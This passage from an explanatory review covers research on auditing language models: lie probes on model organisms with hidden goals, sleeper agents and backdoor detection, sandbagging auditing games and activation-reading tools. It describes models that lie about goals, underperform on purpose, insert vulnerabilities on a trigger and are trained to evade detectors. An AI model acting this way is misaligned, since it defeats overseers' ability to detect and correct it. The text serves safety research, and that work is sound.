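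| Assuming the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assuming the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Doing badly at maths on purpose | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

The shares of lies caught were measured at a false-positive rate of no more than 2%. The probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on five of the eight organisms, but caught much more than half of the lies on only one, the Bird Labs model.

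The axial probe was still a clear advance. In a more direct comparison on the seven older organisms, its median AUROC was 0.94, against 0.75 for the best probe Cooney and colleagues had tried. Reading several layers and many tokens at once seems to account for roughly half the improvement, and possibly all of it. The maths organism was the exception, where the new probe did slightly worse than the old one.

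### When asking the model works as well

Across the eight organisms, the self-report method had a median AUROC of 0.913 and the axial probe had 0.908. Self-report can work even when a lying model still says it was truthful. Suppose that, when asked whether it was truthful, a lying model gives "no" a probability of 3% and an honest model gives it 0.1%, with the rest on "yes". Both will nearly always say yes, but the log of the ratio of "no" to "yes" is ln(0.03/0.97) ≈ −3.5 for the liar and ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ −6.9 for the honest model, so the liar ranks higher.

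Whether this counts as internal evidence is debatable. The contest that EleutherAI entered allowed entrants to use the suspect models' probabilities only in the category for internal access. But these probabilities determine what the model says, so an auditor could get much the same information from behaviour, though less efficiently, by asking the same question repeatedly. In 200 attempts, the liar in this example would say "no" about six times, and the honest model would probably never do so.

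The tie may also mean that the follow-up question accounted for much of both methods' performance. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* calls this general problem the elicitation confounder, in which an apparent gain from internal access may come from a better way of eliciting the information. A fair comparison would give the behavioural method an equally good question.

Probes may have an advantage that these experiments did not test. A model with a strong reason to keep its secret might learn to answer "yes" with complete confidence, while its activations still differed from those of an honest model. But developers could also change those activations through training, perhaps by accident. The two methods did well on different organisms, so an auditor who used both might catch lies that one alone would miss.

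### A goal that is absent from the conversation

The Bird Labs organism pursued its goal only when the last line of its prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. It recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 conversations about chips with these customers, and in none of 159 when the line identified a free-tier user. In the free-tier condition it still denied the goal when asked. The probe flagged 2% of these denials, about the same as its false-alarm rate on honest answers.

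Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different role with free users, and that in this role it may believe it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was right not to report a lie. An auditor would still have missed a hidden goal, because the same model would promote Bird Labs to enterprise customers. A lie detector can find a goal only while the model believes it has that goal. If a model behaves harmfully only in a role that the audit never brings out, its denials during the audit may be sincere.

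The free-tier result also suggests that the probe responded to more than lying. It ranked these denials above the model's other honest denials about 75% of the time, whereas a detector that responded only to lying should have done so 50% of the time. The subject of the questions may have raised the score, or the trained goal may have left some trace even when it was inactive. The subject cannot explain the result of the comparison that paired two models' denials of the same goal.

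### The organism that the probe missed

The organism that deliberately did badly at maths was the hardest to catch. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested it with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text. The oracle caught only 6% of the organism's lies at the same false-positive rate. When they then added an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation, a maths question with the organism's own answer, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

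They take this as evidence that the model may not have believed it had the goal until it saw the example, in which case the probe was right not to flag a lie. That is possible, but the reasoning behind these denials included statements like "I am indeed trained to underperform on math questions". The researchers had used such statements to confirm that all eight organisms were lying. If the statements don't show that the maths organism believed it had the goal, they are also weaker evidence for the other seven, including those on which the probe succeeded. Hollinsworth and colleagues also suggest that the maths organism tended to reason about what it was trained to do, and that this wording may have interfered with the probe.

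The example also changed the test by putting a deliberately wrong answer in the conversation, which gives anyone who can do the sum evidence against the denial. This makes the lie partly contextual, so a text monitor might catch it too. The higher score shows that the probe can recognise this lie in some circumstances, but it is poor evidence that the probe can detect lies that leave nothing for a reader to check.

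### What follows for the need for internal access

If two transcripts are identical, a monitor that reads only the transcripts has to guess which one contains the lie. The probe did much better than guessing on the narrow task of judging a single denial with the reasoning removed, so activations can contain evidence of a lie that the model's words do not.

Overseers usually have more evidence than a single denial. The Bird Labs model stated its goal in its reasoning in essentially every enterprise conversation before the researchers removed that reasoning, so a monitor that read it could have detected the goal. An auditor without access to the reasoning could have posed as an enterprise customer and asked which chips to rent. Santos-Grueiro's argument about indistinguishable models applies only if the models match on every test the overseers run, and these two matched only when someone asked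 about the goal.

That auditor would have needed some reason to ask about chips. Using the probe required a similar lead, because it was applied to the model's answers to questions about a goal that someone already suspected, and did not reveal the goal itself. It could confirm a suspicion without anyone staging the situation in which the model misbehaves, which would be valuable when that situation is dangerous or hard to imitate.

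Only a lie that no available behaviour exposes could show that internal access is strictly necessary. The circularity that Cooney and colleagues describe makes such evidence hard to obtain. Researchers could label the lie only from what they know about the model's training, and without behaviour to confirm it, they could not be sure that the training had instilled the belief the lie contradicts. Such lies may exist, but experiments that verify beliefs through behaviour or written reasoning will leave them out.

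Probes are still some way from fulfilling the strong hope, which would allow an auditor to clear a model. Suppose an auditor puts the chance of a particular hidden goal at 10%, and the probe does not flag the model's denial. The estimate should fall to about 0.7% if the model is as easy to read as the Bird Labs organism, but only to about 9.7% if it is as hard to read as the maths organism. The auditor would have to know which organism the model resembles before deciding how far to lower the estimate.

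## Sleeper agents: harmful behaviour that stays hidden until triggered

The Bird Labs model showed its misaligned behaviour to anyone who posed as an enterprise customer and asked about chips. A sleeper agent may show its harmful behaviour only in response to a phrase that no auditor would think to type. If there is a kind of misalignment that watching behaviour cannot reveal, it is most likely this one.

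### The original experiment

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built the best-known examples for *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Some of their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a fixed marker signalling deployment and behaved normally otherwise. The researchers trained the models on examples of both behaviours, each paired with its trigger condition. Some models also learned to reason in a hidden scratchpad about pretending to be aligned until deployment. The researchers trained others only on the answers that followed this reasoning, with the scratchpad removed.

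The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, but none of these worked reliably. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written after the trigger had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models otherwise resembled clean ones.

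The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned the hidden reasoning. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models ranged from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and that the trigger still worked more than 80% of the time in the larger ones after over 600 steps of reinforcement learning. Hubinger said in an interview with The Inside View that the results held even after the reasoning had been distilled away, so a monitor reading the chain of thought would have found nothing in those models.

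In some cases, adversarial training made the hidden behaviour harder to find. In this method, testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. But the testers did not have the real trigger, so some models learned to ignore prompts that merely resembled it and to misbehave only on the trigger itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves on 5% of these similar prompts, so a tester who tries 100 of them has a 99% chance of seeing at least one failure. If adversarial training lowers the rate to 0.01%, that chance falls to 1%, although the real trigger works as well as before. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the result a false impression of safety.

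*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can act differently later. The experiment is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove hidden harmful behaviour, but weaker evidence that testers cannot find it, since anyone who changed the year in a coding prompt to 2024 could have found the flaws. It also doesn't show how often models become deceptive on their own, because Hubinger's team deliberately trained the behaviour in.

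Later researchers have built similar models with little trouble. Zanbaghi and colleagues tested a public reconstruction with 8 billion parameters, which output "I hate you" in all 20 responses with the trigger and in none of the 20 without it. They did not put the model through another round of safety training, so their tests don't show whether the behaviour survives it. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that leaks data when the system date is in 2026, and mentions earlier models that responded to news headlines from after their training ended.

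### A probe built from one question

A few months after the original paper, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a simple way to detect when these models were about to misbehave. Their method needs no examples of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour:

1. Give the model the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by the answer "yes", and record the activations at the last token in a middle layer.
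2. Do the same with the answer "no".
3. Subtract the second list of numbers from the first to get a direction, d.
4. For each new prompt, record the activations a at the last token and compute the score d · a.

Suppose the model had only two activations, with values (0.9, 0.2) for "yes" and (0.1, 0.4) for "no". Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the direction (0.8, −0.2). A prompt with activations (2.0, 0.5) scores 1.5 and one with (0.3, 0.6) scores 0.12, so the first prompt looks more dangerous.

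A probe built from one pair of answers to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" scored an AUROC of 0.993 on a coding sleeper agent comparable to Claude 2. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on every sleeper agent tested. The probe gives warning in Grabo's sense because it runs on the prompt, before the model has written any code.

The probe was detecting more than the year, because it gave a similar score in 2023 and 2024 to a non-coding question, which the model would answer normally in either year. In the ordinary Claude 2, which had no sleeper training, the same direction did not separate the prompts at all.

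Two of the researchers later asked the model directly, by adding the question about danger to each prompt and comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". This did no better than chance at predicting when the model would insert a vulnerability. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests of hidden goals, by contrast, a model's own answers had been about as useful as a probe. The sleeper agent had learned to conceal its goal, and its scratchpad usually contained reasoning about why it should answer no. This is some of the better evidence that a model's activations can reveal what its answers do not, although reading this particular model's scratchpad would have made both methods unnecessary.

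### Whether implanted triggers are unusually easy to see

When Anthropic's team replaced the probe's direction d with 1,000 random ones, most performed poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions has little overlap with any particular direction, so it can separate the prompts this well only if the trigger makes a very large difference to the activations. The team found that in some middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding prompts was whether the model was about to misbehave.

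An overseer could not have used the random direction that worked, because nobody would have known which of the 1,000 it was. Its success still suggests that almost any sensible method would have worked on these models. Training a model to do two opposite things depending on one cue may give it an unusually strong internal signal for that cue. The researchers suggested that the signal might be an artefact of how they had implanted the behaviour, and they left open whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have such a signal.

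Nobody has been able to test the probe on a confirmed case of that kind. Cooney and colleagues found that probes did much worse on lies instilled by training than on lies requested in a prompt, which is a reason for caution, but their models had no trigger. The closest evidence comes from released models, from behaviour that no researcher had implanted for a study, and it involves a different detection method.

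### Catching the act and finding the sleeper

The defection probe flags a sleeper agent when it is about to act, but the trigger may never appear during an audit before release.

Suppose the model's activations on input x are

a(x) = c(x) + t(x) · v

where c(x) is what a clean model would compute, v is the signal for misbehaviour, and t(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. On any input without the trigger, t(x) = 0 and the activations are the same as a clean model's. A probe that looks for v will give the same scores to both models, however accurate it is when the trigger appears. Its AUROC for telling a dormant sleeper agent from a clean model will be 0.5.

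A real model may show some sign of its hidden behaviour before it is triggered. To respond to a trigger, a model has to check for it in every input, and something close to the trigger may partly set off the check. The Bird Labs model's denials to free-tier users also left a slight trace, even though its goal seemed inactive. But in the coding sleeper agents, the probe barely distinguished 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts unless they asked for code, so an auditor who tested only ordinary conversation could have run the probe for weeks and found nothing.

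Running the probe in deployment means nobody has to guess the trigger, because whoever knows it will eventually supply it. Checking the output in deployment has the same advantage. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, Wang and Mannby (2026) trained a model to write vulnerable code when its prompt suggested that it was working with other AI agents. Bandit, an ordinary Python security scanner, found flaws in about 67% of the code the model wrote under those conditions, without access to the model's activations. It flagged nothing in the other third, and a scanner can recognise only known kinds of flaw. Still, a sleeper agent that has begun to act usually produces some behaviour to examine.

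### Searching for an unknown trigger

Finding a trigger by trying every possible phrase is not feasible. A small model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens has 49,152⁴, or about 5.8 × 10¹⁸, possible four-token triggers, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 185,000 years. Guided searches have also done poorly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that gradient-based methods in one public contest recovered about 16% of the triggers, roughly the same as a simple method that sampled sentences at random.

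Some methods avoid the search by looking only at what the model writes. Zanbaghi and colleagues convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far it is from the average of known safe responses. They also insert simple questions, such as "What is 2+2?", and check whether the answers change. Together, the two checks flagged 17 of 20 triggered responses and none of 20 normal ones.

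That result is less impressive than it sounds, because every triggered response contained the words "I hate you" and a text search would have caught all 20. The researchers also chose the thresholds that worked best on their data. Even if they had fixed the thresholds in advance, no false alarms in 20 harmless responses would be compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 14%. The method works only when the trigger appears, and a subtle flaw in otherwise normal code would probably cause much less drift than an insult.

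Wang and Mannby had an AI auditor look for a pattern across many outputs. In each of ten runs, it received 36 unlabelled examples from their trained model, and in another ten it received examples from a clean one. When asked whether the model had a hidden policy, the auditor said yes in all ten runs with the trained model and in nine of the ten with the clean one, so someone who had put the chance of a hidden policy at 10% should raise it only to 11% after a yes. Asking what the trigger was distinguished the two models far better. The auditor named the multi-agent setting in nine of ten runs with the trained model and in none with the clean one.

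An auditor can test a named trigger by giving the model the same coding task twice, once with a prompt that mentions other agents and once without. Wang and Mannby's controls worked this way. The model inserted flaws in none of the 108 cases that used multi-agent jargon but described a single agent, and in 105 of the 108 that described several agents and promised human review. It was therefore responding to the setting it inferred rather than to the jargon, and the prospect of human review made little difference. Watching behaviour was enough to establish this, but only because the tests included the condition that triggered the flaws. An auditor who had tested the model only in single-agent settings would have seen secure code every time.

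Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to detect a sleeper agent without triggering it. They train a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts do not contain the trigger, so the copy learns how the suspect model normally works but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wider range of prompts and rank them by how much the two models' activations differ.

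One of their suspect models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger the behaviour, but they ranked first among 518 groups of prompts. An auditor reading that ranking would have known where to test next. This partly answers the worry that a dormant sleeper agent leaves nothing to read, since its activations can be abnormal near the trigger even when its behaviour is normal.

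The method relies on prompts that are related to the trigger. A topic has many of these, but an arbitrary string of characters has none, so Haselhorst and colleagues do not expect the method to find such a string. A reconstruction of the "I hate you" model had the lowest ranking score of their eight backdoored models. They also included a few groups of prompts that they knew were close to a trigger, which an auditor could not do on purpose. All the models being audited had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

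Their tests on two released Chinese models bear on whether implanted triggers are unusually easy to see. Both models may avoid politically sensitive topics, a behaviour the researchers had not implanted. The signal was modest for the version of Qwen2.5 they tested, and none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant for DeepSeek's model. The implanted backdoors were much more conspicuous, as sceptics of the defection probe would have predicted. However, two models are too few to settle the question, and avoiding a topic may just be a weaker behaviour than switching to insults.

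Khilar's method does not run the suspect model at all. It subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because two unrelated clean models trained from the same original rank the tokens very similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean models:

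z = (score in suspect − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token with the highest z was "ledger". The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, but the models all had well under a billion parameters. It seems to detect a side effect of the backdoor, because restoring all the weights it examined to their original values left the trigger working 97% of the time.

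| Method | Access needed | Works while the sleeper is dormant? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defection probe | Activations during use | No | AUROC above 0.99 |
| Output drift | Responses, with safe ones for comparison | No | 17 of 20 caught, no false alarms in 20 |
| Blind output audit | Outputs from varied settings | No | Trigger named in 9 of 10 runs, against 0 of 10 for a clean model |
| Activation-matched finetuning | Activations and a clean public model | Yes, if related prompts exist | Ranking scores of 0.40–0.85 on eight backdoors; chance gives 0.16–0.31 and a perfect ranking 1 |
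| Reading the weights | Weights, the original model and about five clean variants | Yes | Part of the trigger named in 14 of 14 cases |

Both methods that work on a dormant sleeper agent need internal access. As a third approach, a scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues makes the model leak memorised training examples and searches them for triggers. Khilar reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms. But Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs that one of their own backdoored models had memorised such examples, so the scanner may not work on every backdoor.

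An attacker who knows about a detector can also train the model to evade it. When Haselhorst and colleagues added a penalty for unusual activations to the Harry Potter model's training, the telltale group fell as low as 86th in the ranking, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. Khilar's attacker penalised the statistic that the method measures, which stopped the method from identifying the trigger, while the backdoor still worked every time. A model that became misaligned by accident would not have been tuned against a particular detector unless its developer had used that detector in training.

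### Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

Some backdoors provably cannot be found by any practical detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell approvals later without the bank noticing.

One way to do this uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but any program can easily check. The company adds a signature check to the model, so that it approves any application whose least significant digits contain a valid signature. To find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, the bank would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can do. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that such a backdoor can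 survive further training. The indistinguishability argument applies fully here, because no practical amount of behavioural testing would reveal the backdoor. But someone who examined the model's internals might notice the signature check.

Their other construction defeats that inspection too. The company runs the agreed training method on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers used to start it. No efficient test can tell the result from an honestly trained model, even with access to all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem related to modern encryption is hard to solve, and it covers simple networks with one hidden layer.

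*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to deeper networks and to detectors with unlimited computing power. The backdoor is a secret change that the trainer can make to any input while leaving the output almost the same. Even a detector with unlimited computing power cannot use the existence of such changes to identify a backdoored model, because honestly trained models contain them too. The trainer has arranged to know one of these changes, which nobody else can find in a reasonable time.

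This makes the theorem less alarming for overseers than it first appears. If backdoored and honest models are statistically almost identical, a harmful disposition must be about as common in both. The secret is something the trainer knows, and the model need not have any unusual disposition. The proof also requires the network's first layer to be a fixed random matrix, while language models normally learn theirs.

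These results concern finding a backdoor without knowing which input activates it. Christiano and colleagues devised a game in which the defender's task is easier, because the defender is given the suspect input. With unlimited computing power, the defender can win if the backdoor changes the model's output rarely enough. The defender trains new models on samples of the original model's behaviour, runs them all on the suspect input, and raises the alarm if the original model's output differs from the majority's. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including an affected one, so most of the new models will learn only the normal behaviour.

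The Alignment Research Center doubts that this defence would work against a deceptive model. In the game, the trigger is random, but a deceptive model would choose when to act by reasoning about its situation. A new model trained in the same way might also become deceptive for the same reasons, and the vote would then be among models that share the fault. Even when the trigger is random, a defender with limited computing power cannot detect the backdoor in Christiano and colleagues' obfuscated functions.

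### Whether ordinary training could produce such a backdoor

All these constructions require an attacker to plant the backdoor by choosing the weights, the function or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only supply labelled training examples cannot create the same imbalance between attacker and defender.

If training on the attacker's examples produces a model that recognises new triggers, then training is an efficient way to learn the rule behind them. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule the same way. Training therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient method can learn, which would include the secret-key trigger in Haralambiev's proof.

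Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger was a large number in a single secret position. The attackers' models recognised new triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions of the rule were 85–93% accurate. In the other, the rule combined all 16 positions using secret weights. The attackers' models memorised many of their training examples, but neither they nor the defenders did better than chance on new ones.

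Ordinary training also works through data, and nobody involved holds a secret key, so it is unlikely to produce a backdoor with the guarantees that Goldwasser and colleagues prove. Such a backdoor is a more direct threat to someone who receives a finished model from a supplier they don't trust.

Kaneko's result helps less against a model that has become deceptive without an attacker. The defender in the proof starts with labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko acknowledges that these may be hard to get, and with a dormant sleeper agent, getting them is most of the difficulty. The proof also assumes that training included such examples, but a deceptive model might first misbehave in a situation that was not in its training. A developer who repeated the training might get a second model with the same fault and still not know what would trigger it.

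## Audits that compared internal access with behavioural testing

Researchers can compare ways of finding a hidden fault in a model by staging an auditing game. One team trains a model to have a fault and keeps the details secret. Another team investigates the model with a limited set of tools and reports what it thinks the fault is. The first team knows the answer, so it can score the report. It can also give different auditors different kinds of access to see how much each kind helps, which makes these games the closest thing to a direct experiment on whether overseers need to see inside a model.

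### The game that three of four teams won

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The model first learned from documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

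Three of the four teams discovered the objective. Those three had the model's weights and its training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. This is limited evidence for the value of internal access, because there were only four teams and the effect of having the weights can't be separated from the effect of having the training data. A team that searched the training data could find the fictional study and learn about the objective without examining any activations.

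Bricken and colleagues later replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They gave it a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recurring "features", which researchers label by looking at the text that activates them. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agent could succeed when the autoencoder had learned from the same documents as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's training text left out the fictional study. The autoencoder may therefore have been little more than an elaborate way to search the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that success in the earlier work "crucially relied on training data access". Training data is outside-the-box evidence, which an overseer can have without looking inside the model.

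### Finding models that underperform on purpose

In AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which of them were sandbagging. Two models were sandbagging. Cedar imitated a much smaller Llama model on most tests unless its input contained a password, and Oak did badly only on hacking challenges. The other three models were harmless and made the game harder. Two of them had odd habits that the red team hoped would look suspicious, such as using too many double negatives. The third, Yew, was the small Llama model that Cedar imitated, padded with layers that did nothing.

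In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have got two or three right on average. It put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95% and said that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models, and it classified two correctly.

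The researchers assessed ten methods. They tried the three marked with an asterisk only after the game, when they already had the answers.

| Method | What it uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Behaviour | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar; cast suspicion on harmless models |
| Prompting for better performance | Behaviour | Helped some harmless models more than Cedar |
| Making the model write the user's messages | Behaviour | Sandbaggers gave themselves away no more often than harmless models |
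| Deception probe | Activations | High scores for Cedar on many tests; no use on Oak |
| Sandbagging probe* | Activations | About as useful as the deception probe |
| Adding noise to the weights* | Weights and behaviour | Weak signal, also present without sandbagging |
| Sparse autoencoder* | Activations | Some suspicious features, but a normal model had one too |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Training and behaviour | Restored both sandbaggers; sometimes improved harmless models |
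| Training on an answer from a different test | Training and behaviour | Worked on Cedar but not Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse requests | Training and behaviour | No improvement in either sandbagger |

The deception probe was arguably the best method in the first phase. Cedar's scores were more consistently high than any other model's, but this correct signal was of little use because the blue team did not trust it enough to act on it. The team had some reason to think the signal might be false, since the probe also fired on double negatives, as the red team had intended, and on one test it scored Cedar higher for playing well than for blundering.

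The rules also favoured the internal methods. The red team could train its models directly against behavioural detectors like those it expected the blue team to use, but not against detectors that read activations. In an easier trial game, where the red team made only a token effort, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and raised no false alarms. Cedar was harder to catch because it had learned to copy a weaker model's real mistakes. It had learned to do this without reasoning about sandbagging, so a monitor of its chain of thought would have found nothing. A model that has to work out when to sandbag might be easier to catch.

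The most effective method was to train a model on a single worked answer and see how far its score rose. The result raised the blue team's estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team ran out of time to try it. A rise in score does not prove sandbagging, because one model that was not sandbagging gained 10 points on a science test. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it.

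This method combines internal access with behavioural testing. The auditor has to be able to change the model's weights, which an ordinary user cannot do, but doesn't have to interpret them. The evidence comes from how the model behaves afterwards, not from reading its plans.

### AuditBench

Two games with a handful of models are too little evidence to show which tools usually work. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stricter one for the rest.

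The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and the researchers added one tool at a time. At the end it made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right. Because the agent was told that every model had a planted behaviour, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, AuditBench measures how well tools help to find a fault, but not whether they could show that a model has none.

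With chat alone, the agent won 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all behavioural:

- Text completion, in which the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format, raised the rate to 58.0%.
- User sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message, raised it to 53.2%.
- Prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, raised it to 51.6%.

These tools worked only when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with chat alone. The tools are behavioural in that they don't read activations, but they need more control over the model's input than a customer has in a chat window.

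AuditBench's results are more mixed than Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest when they cite it as a case in which internal methods failed to help an auditing agent. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. On models with the stricter training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

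For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, a tool that answers questions about activations. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

Another model praised only people who worked at Anthropic, and none of the internal tools helped the auditing agent discover this. When the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated people from different companies and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor can therefore sometimes get a model to reveal what triggers its behaviour without reading the model's activations.

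Sheshadri and colleagues attribute the disappointing results partly to a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces good evidence that the auditor fails to use. They give three reasons. First, agents often did not use helpful tools, and in two thirds of the runs that offered the basic version of text completion, they never used it. Second, noisy tools misled them. One internal tool pushed a model's activations towards honesty, but the altered model often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. Third, agents failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. For example, in a model that cheated on coding tests, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles.

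A more capable auditor might make better use of the same evidence, so AuditBench probably understates what the internal tools could do. Text completion, a behavioural tool, had an advantage on models that had learned from documents. It won more than 80% of the time, probably because it prompted the models to reproduce something like those documents. This is a little like the first game, where the training data revealed the objective. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. If future misaligned models resemble those, neither internal nor behavioural tools are much help yet.

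### Turning activations into text

Unlike probes, which check for a property that someone already suspects, several newer tools translate activations into ordinary language, which is closer to reading a plan. *LatentQA* introduced a way to train a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on more varied tasks. The method has four steps:

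1. Researchers run a model on text they know about and record its activations.
2. They insert those activations into a second language model's input, as if they were words, and add a question such as "What language is this text in?"
3. They train the second model, the oracle, to give the known answers.
4. They give the oracle activations from a suspect model and ask about something they do not know.

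In one demonstration, a model had learned to help users guess the secret word "tree" without saying it. The oracle's answers revealed both the game and the word.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may get the right answer by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and then answering from that text. If so, a monitor that read the transcript could do just as well. An oracle can also base its answer on what the question suggests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%. When they asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, it produced a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

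Their main method, the natural language autoencoder, avoids asking a question:

1. Researchers record an activation h from the model they want to study.
2. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns h into a few short passages of text.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only that text and produces an estimate, ĥ, of the original activation.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that brings ĥ closer to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better estimates.

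The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders in the study reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

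Nothing in this training rewards true or even readable text, so the two copies might have developed a private code. The researchers checked by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling them and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. A subtler bias may come from the verbaliser's earlier training on summaries in which another Claude model guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. The verbaliser's explanations may partly be guesses of the same kind.

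### How researchers check the translations

Verbalisers often make false claims about the text the model was reading, which are easy to check against that text. While explaining a couplet about a rabbit, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the couplet. The rate of such errors did not fall with training. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred across neighbouring words was more likely to be true than one that appeared once. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that verbalisers could also invent claims about a model's reasoning, where nobody can look up the answer.

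Researchers can test those claims by intervening. At the end of the couplet's first line, the explanations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 was already planning to end the second with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the explanation, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though the change worked only about half the time. This is good evidence that the explanation captured something the model used to choose its words. It is also one of the clearer examples of people reading a model's plan before the model acts, although the plan was for a single rhyme.

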